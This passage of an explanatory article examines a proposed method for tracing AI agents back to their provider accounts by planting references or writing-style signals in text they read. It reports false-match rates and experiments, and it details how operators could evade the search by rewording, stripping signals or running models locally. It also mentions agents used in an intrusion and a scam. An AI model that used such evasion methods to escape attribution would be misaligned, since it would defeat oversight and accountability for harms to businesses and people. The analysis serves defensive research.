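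Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals in the meaning or style of the text. The supplier's reply could sound impatient, mention a family holiday and put every question at the end of a paragraph. Rewording or even translating an email usually leaves most of these features in place. The provider looks for them with a classifier, a program trained to recognise each one.

Plenty of people write impatient emails, so one such signal identifies nobody. The authorised body draws a secret set of k signals from a longer list, and a session counts as a match if the provider finds at least m of them. Suppose each signal occurs naturally in a fraction p of sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an unrelated session matches is:

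P = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = m to i = k

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i signals from k. If p is 10% and the rule is seven of nine, there are 36 ways to have exactly seven signals, each with a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9². Together these come to about 2.9 in a million, and adding the chances of eight or nine signals brings the total to 3.0 in a million.

The threshold matters a great deal. This table also assumes that the provider's classifier detects each planted signal 90% of the time:

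| Signals required | Chance that an unrelated session matches | Chance of finding the right session |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 891 in a million | 99.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 in a million | 94.7% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 in a billion | 38.7% |

Real signals aren't independent, so seven of nine is a worse compromise than it looks. For example, someone who writes impatiently is also more likely to write short sentences and skip the greeting.

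### Three experiments

Chocron and colleagues tested these signals in three settings, none of which involved real users:

- For conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial chats of twelve messages each. A language model rewrote one of the human side's messages for each signal, using a list of thirty writing habits.
- For web pages, they took 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added signals such as a particular layout or style.
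- For security exercises, they built an agent that attempted fifteen practice challenges on isolated test websites, and marked the pages it had to read.

Exact references worked almost perfectly against operators who didn't resist. In the conversations and the security exercises, a simple text search recovered every one. The results for signals carried by meaning, with five signals planted each time, were more mixed:

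| Setting | Unmarked sessions or pages tested | Signals required | Marked ones found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 180,000 | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | About 200,000 | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Security exercises | 150 | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

These false-match rates are much too high to justify accusing anyone. If 10,000 conversations were active in the search window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches alongside the right one. Planting nine signals in each conversation and requiring six for a match reduced false matches to 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000, but the search missed about a fifth of the marked conversations. A large provider might have a million sessions active at once, and even this stricter rule would then produce about 2,000 false matches.

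In the security exercises, the detectors were far from independent. An ordinary session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors, or 22.5%. If the detectors were independent, seven chosen at random would all go off in about three of every 100,000 sessions. The measured rate was 1.8%, roughly 600 times the predicted rate. This measurement is rough because there were only 150 sessions, but even one false match among them would give a rate of 0.7%, still far above the prediction.

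The detection rates may also be somewhat too high. The marked web pages and security sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text, and the researchers didn't compare texts of equal length. Artificial chats from one small model are also probably more alike than real customers' conversations.

Chocron and colleagues rightly present the output as a ranked list of candidates for people to review. An authorised body could also repeat the test an hour later with different signals and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If chance matches were independent, about two of the 150 innocent accounts (1.5%) would remain. In practice more would remain, because a customer whose conversations matched once may well have similar ones later.

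### Operators who resist

An operator who knows about the protocol can try to remove the signals. The researchers first had a program reword everything the agent read. Then they gave the program the full list of possible signals, though not the ones in use, and had it replace every one it found. The rules were the same as before:

| Setting | No resistance | General rewording | Replacing listed signals |
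|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Security exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Web pages held up well because a page's menu, headings and text all show its purpose, so a program that changes one of them leaves the others. In a short chat message, a signal may appear only once.

Planting more signals made conversations harder to clean. When the researchers planted nine, the search still found 84.7% of the conversations after the program had replaced the listed signals. The replacement also made messages more than twice as long and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers. An agent running a refund scam could hardly function if it lost a quarter of the order numbers and prices in its email.

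An operator could instead ignore any message that contains enough of the listed signals to risk a match. The operator doesn't know which signals are in use, so they have to count all of them, and ordinary messages contain many. At the strict settings the researchers chose for this test, the agent would have ignored 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of security sessions. A scammer who contacts thousands of people might accept that loss, but an agent that has to finish a particular job usually couldn't.

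These results are encouraging for tracing operators who keep using a hosted model, but the easiest way for an operator to avoid the search is to stop using one.

### Models on the operator's own computers

When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, it first sent records of the attack to hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines, so this analysis sent none of the attacker's data outside the company. An attacker can also run a model on their own machines, which leaves investigators no provider's log to search.

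Chocron and colleagues reply that even serious attackers have used hosted models, because these models are more capable and easier to set up. In one of their examples, a suspected state-backed group used Anthropic's Claude Code in a 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty targets. But the advantage of hosted models may not last. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those behind the July intrusion.

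Many people use free models through a hosting company, which can search its logs like any other provider. If an operator instead rents a computer from a cloud company and installs the model there, the cloud company knows who pays for the computer but normally has no record of what the model read. Investigators would then have to start from a network address, as they would with a human attacker.

A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. The agent may use a model that runs on its operator's own computer or comes from a provider that doesn't take part. The log may be gone, or a summary may have removed the signal. Finding nothing would not clear the pump firm if it denied placing the order.

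### Missing logs and reluctant providers

The protocol depends on providers keeping logs until someone asks for them. Hugging Face announced its breach three days after it shut the intruder out. If a provider had kept records for only 72 hours, as Google's business service once did, the last entries on the intruder would have been expiring that day. OpenAI could tell the Australian agencies in September about events in June only because it still had the records. Keeping logs longer would make more agents traceable, but it would also expose more of customers' private information to theft or court demands.

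Chocron and colleagues also assume that the provider searches honestly, and they leave out providers that protect the operator. In July, OpenAI was both provider and operator, so if Hugging Face had been able to send it a search request, it would have been asking the company to find evidence against itself. The search would also have had to cover OpenAI's internal tests, because searching only customers' accounts would have found nothing.

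OpenAI came forward within a day of making the connection, but outside researchers, not OpenAI, made the wiki activity public. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had given independent auditors data from only one week of the agents' activity. If a provider says it found no match, an affected business has no way to check that answer.

Regulators could test providers without reading anyone's logs. An inspector could open an ordinary account, have an agent read a page with a planted reference, and send the provider a search request through the usual channel. A provider that repeatedly failed to find the inspector's account would need to explain why. This test wouldn't show whether the provider also searched its internal tests. Checking that would require an audit.

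### Who could authorise a search

Every search also covers people who did nothing wrong. The provider checks each session that was active in the window, which might include someone asking about a divorce or an illness. The provider runs the search itself, so the authorised body doesn't see those sessions. This protects customers well if the signal is a random reference, which an unrelated session will almost never contain, but less well if the signals are style or topic, because innocent accounts will appear among the results.

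A government could also use the method to find people it dislikes. Officials could put a random reference on a web page about a banned protest, then ask providers which accounts had received it. They would get a list of everyone whose AI assistant had read the page. Better accuracy would not prevent this misuse, because every match would already be correct.

Chocron and colleagues would let police forces, platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure companies and other accountable organisations make requests. Providers would check who was asking, limit the number of requests, record them for auditors and keep each one secret from the operator, at least during the search. These precautions are sensible, but they would not stop the officials in the protest example, who would be authorised and might make only one request.

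The decision should probably depend on what happens after a match. The supplier with the unwanted emails only needs the provider to warn the agent's operator, which it can do without revealing the operator's identity to anyone. An abuse team at an email company could reasonably authorise that, as long as it had evidence of the emails and had sent the reference only to the agent responsible. A small supplier could get help this way within hours.

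Revealing a name should require approval from a court or a similarly independent body, as *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* proposes. The judge would need to know what harm the agent had done and who else was likely to have read the planted text. In the protest page case, the judge would quickly learn that officials had put the page where anybody could read it. If the match relied on style or topic, the judge should also ask for a second test or other evidence, because even the 0.2% rate would put many innocent customers on a large provider's list. The account holder should get a chance to respond before anyone treats the match as proof, since the account may be stolen, like the one the agents used in July.
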